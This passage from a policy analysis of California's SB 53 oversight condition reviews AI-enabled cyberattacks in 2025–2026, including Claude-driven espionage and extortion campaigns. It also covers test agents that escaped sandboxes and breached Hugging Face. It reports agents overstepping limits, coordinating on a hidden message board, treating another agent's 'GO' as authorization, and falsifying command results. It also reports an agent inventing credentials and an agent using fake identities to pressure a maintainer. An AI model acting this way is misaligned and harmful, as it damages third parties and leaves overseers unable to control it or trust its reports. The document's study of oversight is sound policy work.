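A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems without further guidance, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. It then gave the operators a write-up, and a person had to approve the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials. People reviewed these and decided whether Claude could use them to reach other machines, especially sensitive ones. Claude then searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value, and people made the final decision about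 what to take and keep.

It isn't entirely clear how much that last decision controlled. In the report's example of a database theft, Claude downloaded the results to a "local system" before a person approved the final selection. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network. But *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers who later reviewed the campaign, concluded that a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine.

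The usually quoted estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" comes from a shorter web post with the same title as the full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The full report doesn't count the human decisions, but it gives examples of how long people spent on them. Claude might work for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

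Anthropic's description of this arrangement happens to use all three of the statute's terms. It describes Claude as working with "minimal human oversight", but also mentions people in "strategic supervisory roles" and "human intervention" at important moments. A lawyer could quote it to argue either that the condition was met or that it wasn't. Anthropic was describing an attack rather than interpreting SB 53, so its choice of words shouldn't carry much weight.

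### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in GTG-1002, and that people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. Its analysts based these estimates on the speed and number of requests and on patterns of activity. Hacking has no standard unit of work, though, so the share depends heavily on the unit an analyst picks.

In both of the report's examples, the operator did between 1 and 14 percent of the work measured by time, and far less than 1 percent measured by number of actions, since the model made thousands of requests and people made perhaps six big decisions. But people made nearly all the choices about whom to attack and whether to go ahead. A person can supervise work while doing very little of it, so the 80 to 90 percent figure, even if it is accurate, is poor evidence that the campaign lacked meaningful oversight.

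Some outside researchers doubted that it was. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, criticized the report for not listing technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other investigators could have checked. Anthropic also corrected its web post the day after publishing it. It had first written that the AI made "thousands of requests per second", when the AI had made thousands of requests in total at its peak, often several per second.

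Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Some of the 80 to 90 percent of the work it did was therefore worthless, and the operators had to check what it told them, which is evidence of real supervision. If the sceptics are right that people did more than the company estimated, GTG-1002 is even further from meeting the oversight condition.

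### The extortion case from August 2025

An earlier campaign, labelled GTG-2002, had a different division of labour. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a single criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

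The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions with a cover story, preferred methods and rules for ranking possible victims. Claude still made many of the decisions, including how to get into networks, which data to take and, after studying the victims' finances, how much to demand. In the company's simulated summary of one session, the criminal turns off confirmations and tells Claude to move on to the next victim when it finishes.

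In November, Anthropic compared the two cases and described the people in the earlier operations as "very much still in the loop". They were apparently present more often than the spies, who stayed away for hours but made the main decisions themselves. The extortionist, by contrast, let Claude help decide what to steal and how much to demand for it. "Supervision" better describes the extortionist's role and "intervention" perhaps the spies', but either is enough under the statute if it is meaningful.

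### Campaigns from 2026

The most hands-on attacker in the 2026 reports may have been one of the least skilled. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service a map of a victim's internal network and working passwords, then asked for a step-by-step plan to get further in.

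The attacker then had to carry out the plan. When conditions differed from what the AI had predicted, the attacker often couldn't adapt and usually moved on to an easier victim. AWS found that the attacker could not fix failed exploits or compile new ones. So the model contributed a lot to the campaign's scale, but a person broke into the systems using ordinary hacking tools and AI-written scripts.

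Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Models did more of the attacking in these operations. One was GTG-20006, a Russian espionage campaign that the company linked to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. The campaign targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The spies also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

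A person made each targeting decision in that campaign and directed Claude as it ran commands on victims' systems. Much of the routine work required no human involvement. When security software detected the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote them until the software no longer detected them. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access credentials and copied files from victims' cloud storage. The person mainly stepped in to improve the instructions that drove these processes.

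The criminals in another set of cases, GTG-50014, gave their agents more freedom. Anthropic suspected that they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. The operators gave an agent a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let it work until it finished, examining the system, writing and running programs, and summarizing the results. Very often, the operators may not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

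One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to steal data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected sign-in credentials for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the criminals stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. People still ran the extortion, although the agents could find and copy the data.

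In the cases in the September report, Anthropic found that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the AI's findings. It also cautioned that more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. This supports the policy objection that the oversight condition leaves out some of the most damaging attacks. These cases don't show that supervision made the attacks worse, since skilled attackers may both supervise more and choose more valuable targets.

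Some of the automation in these reports only collected public material, which isn't an attack. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, had thirteen agents gathering publicly accessible documents and social media posts on a schedule, with no human in the loop. The group also broke into companies' systems, and its members took a more active part in those intrusions. Counting the whole operation as "autonomous" would lump the supervised hacking in with the unattended collection.

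On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the clearest case of an unattended attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's investigators believed it was the first cyberattack that AI had run from start to finish with no human in the loop. The system, which the investigators called "exploit_agent", compares versions of widely used software from before and after a security fix, works out what flaw the fix repaired, writes code to exploit the flaw, and runs that code automatically against systems.

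Somebody still built or installed the system, and a configuration file had instructions for where the user should enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation". The victim data investigators found pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which could reflect a human choice of targets. "No human in the loop" here seems to describe an attack that somebody wanted but nobody approved or guided once it was running. This differs from the incidents in which an agent attacked without being asked.

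Other reports from late 2026 suggest that such tools are spreading. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked attackers who used autonomous agents to automate break-ins across several kinds of system. Their work was for a security company, Palo Alto Networks, rather than an AI developer. ITPro quoted John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat team, on criminals who ran a mass exploitation campaign in six hours with a multi-agent system they had put on a hacked organization's cloud servers. In six hours, people could make several decisions but could not read everything that many agents did.

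Governments have begun to report AI-assisted attacks too. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, of which four succeeded and two hit critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned of attacks that led to unauthorized payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). These reports help show how common the attacks are becoming, but the labels "using AI agents" and "AI-assisted" could fit any of cases 2 to 4.

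### Who made the decisions

The table compares the six campaigns with the most information about what people did. The last column shows which of the five cases is closest in human involvement only, since none of the campaigns matches the $1.2 billion in damage that those cases assume.

| Campaign | Who chose the targets | Who approved the break-in | Who decided what to take | Who collected the money | Known harm | Closest case |
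|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage, 2025 | People | People, after Claude reported its findings | Claude sorted the data and people approved the final selection | Nobody, as the aim was spying | About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins | 3 |
| GTG-2002, extortion, 2025 | The operator and Claude, partly from scans | No separate approval reported | Largely Claude | The operator demanded it, but no payment was reported | At least 17 organizations potentially affected | Between 3 and 4 |
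| FortiGate break-ins, 2026 | The attacker, from automated scans | The attacker | The attacker, with AI-written plans and scripts | No payment reported, though AWS suspected a financial motive | Over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | 1 |
| GTG-20006, espionage, 2026 | A person, one target at a time | A person directed Claude's commands | A person for some thefts and scheduled jobs for others | Nobody, as the aim was spying | More than 20 organizations targeted | 3, with some parts like 4 |
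| GTG-50014, extortion, 2026 | Operators, often using passwords that automated searches had found | Operators set a goal and agents handled the steps | Mostly agents, within a general goal | Operators made the demands | Over a terabyte stolen from one company, and data from about 200 customers of another | Between 3 and 4 |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Unclear, though people may have set the range | Nobody | Unclear | Unclear | French websites apparently targeted, with no figure for losses | 4 |

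It is also unclear whether every model in the table is a frontier model, because these reports don't give the amount of computing used in training. AWS didn't name the AI services, and exploit_agent combined leading commercial models with others that ran on the attackers' own machines. An attack carried out only by a smaller model would fall outside the definition no matter who supervised it.

### How the two readings treat the campaigns

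The FortiGate break-ins don't meet the condition on either reading, for the same reason as case 1. The AI services planned the attacks and wrote the tools, but a person carried out the attacks. That person also decided whether to use each plan and when to give up, which weakens the argument that someone who follows a model's plan step by step is only carrying out the model's decisions.

GTG-1002 does not meet the condition under the narrow reading. People picked every target and could have stopped each attack before the break-in, so their intervention was meaningful even though it was rare.

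On the broad reading, the result depends on what the operators did in those two to ten minutes. They were part of a professional, well-resourced group, and they knew or soon learned that Claude's reports were unreliable, so they probably read them with some care. If they did, the campaign as a whole had meaningful oversight. The best argument for the opposite result treats one long stretch of database theft as separate conduct, since Claude worked for up to six hours before anyone reviewed its work. That argument is stronger if the data left the network before the review.

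The same difficulty is sharper in the Russian espionage campaign. A person chose each target and directed Claude's commands, so most of the campaign does not meet the condition under either reading. But nobody took part when the scheduled jobs copied files from victims' cloud storage. If a court looked at those jobs separately, they would probably count as unsupervised under the broad reading. Under the narrow reading, they would more likely count as part of a campaign that a person was running.

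GTG-2002 is harder to classify because the operator was present but delegated so much to Claude. The narrow reading excludes it if he was steering Claude during the break-ins, as the company's phrase "in the loop" suggests. The broad reading could also exclude it if he followed what Claude was doing and could have stopped it. The disabled confirmations suggest weaker oversight, but they don't prove that he wasn't watching, because he could still have read Claude's output as it appeared.

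The two readings are most likely to give different results in the ShinyHunters cases. An operator who sets a goal, reads the agent's summary and then sets another goal is directing the attack, which would usually count as meaningful oversight under the narrow reading. The broad reading also requires the operator to understand what the agent was doing. If the operator didn't understand the victim's systems and left the details to the AI, a summary might not tell them enough to decide whether to stop or change the attack. Some of these break-ins could therefore meet the condition under the broad reading. Where an operator gave one instruction and didn't come back until the agent had finished, the attack would probably meet the condition even under the narrow reading, as case 4 does.

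Google's exploit_agent meets the condition on the broad reading if the account of it is right. Like case 4, it probably also meets the condition on the narrow reading, except in the widest version of that reading.

### A proposed test from research on cyber weapons

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, October 2026) offers a more formal way to measure human control, although it concerns governments' cyber weapons and doesn't interpret SB 53. It defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that a state authorizes and that then chooses targets from a set, and its actions against them, without a person approving the individual attack in real time.

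They score each weapon from 0 to 1 on whether its operators understand it (U), can predict its actions (P), can override it (O), have time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A). The total is a weighted average in which the power to override counts the most:

Human control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Nayak and colleagues compare this total with a threshold based on the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilian from military targets and to avoid disproportionate harm. The threshold rises with the chance that a target is civilian. It is 0.875 when that chance is 85 percent and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. All eleven real operations they scored fell below both values, between 0.19 and 0.66.

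They also excluded three incidents. In their definition section, they say this is because a human authorized each action against each target, but in their case section they give that reason for only two. Those are SolarWinds, in which Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used software, and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. They excluded the third, the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack in the United States, because criminals rather than a state carried it out, and they describe it as "plausibly autonomous". The paper is therefore a precedent for excluding attacks that people direct closely, but a weaker one than its definition section suggests.

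In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so it doesn't fit the paper's definition of an autonomous weapon very well. But they didn't authorize each action, so it doesn't clearly fit the reason for the exclusions either. The definition leaves much the same gap as SB 53 does around case 3.

The scores are of limited use for the oversight condition. None of the eleven operations is a campaign run by a modern AI model, and they include older malicious software such as NotPetya, a self-spreading program from 2017. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are illustrative. Like SB 833, their test sets a standard for good control, so an operation could fail it and still have had meaningful oversight.

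Their categories of understanding, power to override and time to intervene are more helpful than their totals, because they are close to the broad reading's criteria and distinguish the campaigns better than a percentage of work does. The spies behind GTG-1002 could refuse a break-in before it happened. Some of the ShinyHunters operators could presumably have stopped their agents just as easily, but may not have understood enough to know when they should.

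### Which campaigns investigators notice

These campaigns are not a representative sample. Anthropic described the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it had found. It found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, so the report provides little evidence of what attackers could do with them.

A broader study suggests that less autonomous use is more common. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 percent used AI to develop tools or other attack capabilities, most often malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Many of the attackers in the study were probably close to case 1, which neither reading covers. But the researchers included only accounts with enough detail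 to classify, and they found that AI use inside victims' networks was growing.

An AI developer mostly sees what people do with its own models. If an attacker asks Claude for a plan and uses another company's agent to carry it out, each company sees only part of the campaign. Stolen accounts also make an attacker's requests harder to identify. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations on stolen access keys, so his requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no records with its developer.

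Investigators outside the AI companies can fill some of these gaps, but they often depend on luck. AWS learned so much about the FortiGate attacker because the attacker had left plans, code and victims' details on a publicly accessible server. Few careful attackers would do that, so careless ones may be overrepresented in the record.

The bias could make unattended attacks look more common than they are, because agents that send several requests a second are easier to spot than a person who asks for help with one program. Google's investigators also found that automated tools leave noisy traces, according to Otto. But the bias could also make unattended attacks look less common, because the most autonomous systems might run on private computers, where no AI company can see them.

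## Attacks carried out without a person directing them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked for the attack, which is the best-documented real counterpart to case 5, where a business gives an agent a lawful task and the agent wrecks another company's systems while carrying it out. Like the human-directed campaigns, the breach can be used to test only the oversight condition, because no account of it reports losses anywhere near $1 billion.

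### The test and the early warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without the filters that block high-risk hacking in its public products, to measure the most the models could do.

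The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct access to the internet. They got out through a service inside OpenAI's network that let them fetch ordinary software packages. Impossible tasks probably made them more likely to look for a way out. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

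Staff saw several signs of trouble before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through the package service, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't need to stop.

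The agents' activity continued until it knocked out the service on July 4. The next day, staff discovered the intrusion, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

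### The attack of July 11 to 13

On July 8, agents found new ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages through the rebuilt service. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them. On July 11, agents used those credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands there. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. By July 13, they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and taken some private data.

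Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The researchers estimated that about 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

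OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but the outside researchers concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had developed a universal way to cheat within four hours, but their messages and reasoning show that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for that, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

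Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access and disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's staff found the agents after a security alert. By then, the agents had also taken control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research network. Staff connected the two incidents on July 20, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

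### What the outside researchers could check

Wijk and colleagues could examine the agents' actions much more closely than those of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI limited the period under study to June 26 through July 13, and the agreed questions were mostly about the agents. The effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope. Nearly everything known about human oversight of the agents therefore comes from OpenAI.

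The researchers spent six days on site and could not query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but the researchers said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warned that the agents had made mistakes and said they could not rule out that the agents had deliberately deceived them.

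The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledged that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. The evidence is fairly strong on how many agents there were and how they cooperated, but weaker on who was watching them.

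### Whether anyone was overseeing the agents

OpenAI's employees designed the test and started the runs, but they did not direct the attack on Hugging Face. At its widest, the narrow reading excludes any attack that a person ordered. It would still not exclude this one, because staff ordered attacks on test programs, and the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in its own target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

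An attack that no person directed may still have had meaningful human oversight, because a person can oversee an attack without having wanted it. The answer also depends on which part of the episode counts as the attack. The table gives the most likely answer for each part, without considering the amount of damage.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did | Was the oversight condition met? |
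|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 to July 5 | Took control of OpenAI's package service | Traced an alert to the test and let it continue, then took the service offline on July 5 | Doubtful |
| July 8 to 13 | Reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | No known response during the attack | Probably |
| July 13 to 20 | Took control of machines in OpenAI's research network | Received an alert on July 19 and began stopping the tests | Probably, until the alert |

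The decision on June 27 resembles the case discussed earlier, in which an employee notices an attack, has the power to stop it and lets it continue. On the narrow reading, this was probably oversight, though poor. On the broad reading, the answer depends on whether the on-call staff understood enough of what the agents were doing to make a real decision.

Staff shut down the service and tightened its settings, but after the restart the agents attacked Hugging Face by routes that staff didn't know about. A lawyer for the developer might argue that May to July was one long episode, and that staff plainly intervened in it through the shutdown and the new settings. But dealing with the earlier intrusion did not mean that staff were supervising the later one, which nobody had noticed.

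Hugging Face's employees intervened too, by cutting off the agents' access. The word "human" could literally include them, but then an attack could fail to meet the condition because the victim defended itself, even if the victim had already lost $2 billion. "Oversight" and "supervision" normally refer to someone in charge of whoever is acting, and a court would probably read "intervention" the same way. Under that interpretation, a criminal's control could still count as human oversight, because the criminal is in charge of the agent.

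The agents supervised one another a good deal. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments posted on the message board while it was active, and others used words such as "hold" and "veto" to manage shared tools. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its task did not include attacking a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. Similar messages from a person would be strong evidence of supervision, but these don't count because the statute refers only to human oversight.

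*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, supports treating the breach as unsupervised. It calls the breach the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish against its developer's intentions. It contrasts the breach with the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which people gave Claude "direction and oversight". The memo does not interpret the oversight condition, but it says the breach probably fell below the state laws' reporting thresholds.

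ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, calling the breach "the first autonomous agent cyber attack". Google's investigators made a similar claim about exploit_agent in November, but a person intended that attack to happen.

### Monitors that exist and monitors that work

In July, OpenAI scanned the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many of its training runs for signs of misconduct, but it did not do this for these tests. Its network security tool covered the systems involved, but the alert that exposed the agents came six days after their activity involving Hugging Face had ended.

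Having security staff, sandboxes and alerts can't be enough to count as meaningful oversight, though someone could argue that a company with them was overseeing its agents badly. An unused power to stop an attack isn't enough either. If having such tools were enough, almost no attack by a large developer's own agents would meet the condition.

A test based on whether the oversight worked would cause the opposite problem. Effective oversight by someone who doesn't want an attack would stop it, so every undirected attack that succeeded would count as unsupervised, even if a person had followed it closely and made an honest mistake. A security guard who watches the screens all night but mistakes a burglar for a cleaner has still supervised the building, though badly, unlike a guard who leaves the screens off.

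A more workable test is whether a person was following the agents closely enough to recognize an attack in time to stop it. Nobody is known to have done this between July 8 and July 13, so the attack on Hugging Face probably met the condition under both readings.

The answer might have been different if OpenAI had been monitoring the agents' reasoning. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though it had the benefit of hindsight because it improved its monitors after studying this incident. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

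If staff had received that alert, read the agents' messages and wrongly let the run continue, the attack would have had human oversight, at least on the narrow reading. The decision on June 27 leads to the same odd result, but this result gives developers no reason to switch off their monitors.

Good oversight also requires accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the results of some of their own commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts. These were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, not at human reviewers. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false results the outside researchers found in the transcripts. If agents became good at falsifying results, a person could read an entire log and still not know what the agents were doing.

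The breach matches case 5 on the most important point, because no one was following the agents' work while they attacked. But OpenAI had set its agents a hacking task, so its staff had more reason to watch them than the business in case 5 had to watch its agent. OpenAI's agents also broke through restrictions, whereas the agent in case 5 may have stayed within its permissions. The escape by OpenAI's agents could bring the breach under the separate item on a model evading its developer's control, which has no oversight condition. The oversight condition matters more when an agent attacks through access that somebody deliberately gave it.

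### Other attacks that nobody ordered

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that its staff ran 122 times with seven models. They left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do.

In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

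The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, so nobody was watching what the agents did for up to three days.

People eventually switch off nearly every agent, so an intervention should count only if it comes early enough to affect the attack. If the maintainer had accepted the code on July 26 and it had wrecked thousands of computers that night, stopping the agent two days later would hardly have been a meaningful intervention. But the attack hadn't succeeded when staff ended it, so their intervention arguably counted.

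This incident is closer to case 5 than the Hugging Face breach is. The agent had permission to use the internet, and its instructions didn't forbid deceiving people. AISI stresses that the agent did not escape from its sandbox. It would be harder to argue that the agent had evaded anyone's control, so if it had caused enough damage, whether the attack counted could have depended on the oversight condition.

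Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. A later search of the company's transcripts, including a close review of 9.2 million, found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

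People in those tests wanted Claude to attack something, which makes the incidents somewhat more human-directed than the Hugging Face breach, but they thought the targets were simulated. A supervisor might understand every command and still see no reason to stop the test, because they wouldn't know the target was real. Neither reading deals well with that mistake, though the broad reading would probably treat the oversight as inadequate because the supervisor lacked a crucial fact.

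Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models while it reviewed incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions while accessing federal government websites.

The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have described in detail happened during testing, usually with safeguards off. OpenAI found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Case 5, in which an ordinary business's agent attacks another company, is therefore still hypothetical.

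Under the laws, catastrophic risk can come from a developer's own development or use of a model, so testing isn't treated as a lesser danger. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach victims through software they rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### How much of an attack still needs a person

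AISI also runs controlled tests on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to break into by itself. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version did better and also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

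The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Simulated network | Model | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
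| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, after a technical fault stopped a twelfth run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

This is rapid progress for eight months. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience.

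The conditions in Zero Energy favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no defenders were trying to stop the models. A setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. In an earlier description of its ranges, AISI noted that the attacker starts with a foothold in the network and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. A real attacker has to find a way in first, and setting off alarms may alert people who can stop the attack.

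Results were more mixed in another test, a set of challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

A cyber range is a good model of the technical part of case 4, because a person supplies the target and the goal and the agent does the rest. Similarly, under OpenAI's internal safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". These rules treat a person who sets only the goal as contributing very little to an attack, although a company's rules can't define the words of a statute.

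The ranges leave out much of what criminals do, such as picking a victim worth attacking, negotiating a ransom and collecting the money without getting caught. In the human-directed campaigns, people usually did at least some of those jobs themselves.

The Hugging Face breach fills part of this gap, because the agents chose their own target and found their own way through the defences of a working business. But few criminals could match the resources OpenAI used. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and given some of them far more computing time than its public products allow. Hugging Face also detected the attack and shut the agents out.

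Ransom matters less to the legal definition than to criminals, because an agent could destroy $1.2 billion in property without collecting any money. The attacks in cases 4 and 5 both involve destruction. But none of these tests measured how much damage an agent could do after taking over a network, so they can't show how likely a loss of that size is.

Models that attackers can run privately may soon have similar abilities. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent advances. If they do, a hacker could run an attack from a private computer, where no one else could oversee it.

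## Whether the condition changes what developers must do

Some frontier models can now carry out a long attack on a test network without human help, so the oversight condition probably makes little difference to what their developers have to plan for. It matters more after an attack, when a developer has to decide whether to report the harm. Both duties rely on the definition of catastrophic risk, but developers apply it to possible attacks when they plan and to an actual attack when they report.

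### Planning for attacks that haven't happened

Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", according to AGORA's copy of SB 53. The framework must also describe how they choose safeguards and how they review those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

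For hacking, all of this work depends on whether the model could foreseeably carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. Even if every known hacker had read everything an agent proposed, the next hacker might let the agent act unsupervised.

In case 3, a hacker approves a few stages of the attack and the agent does the rest. Before release, the developer can test whether its model could finish such an attack without the approvals. If it could, another hacker could just name a target and leave the rest to the model, as in case 4. Case 4 probably meets the condition on either reading, so the developer would have to assess that risk even if case 3 didn't count.

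The answer changes if the model gets stuck and needs the hacker to correct it. The attack could then succeed only with meaningful human intervention, so it wouldn't meet the condition on either reading, and the developer could leave it out of the assessments that the law requires. But a hacker who helps only before the attack starts, such as by giving the agent a stolen password, hasn't supervised what follows.

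A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks doesn't by itself create a catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that its safeguards make a huge attack too unlikely to be a material risk, or that a model able to take over a test network still couldn't destroy $1 billion in property. Both arguments also apply to supervised attacks, so they don't depend on the oversight condition.

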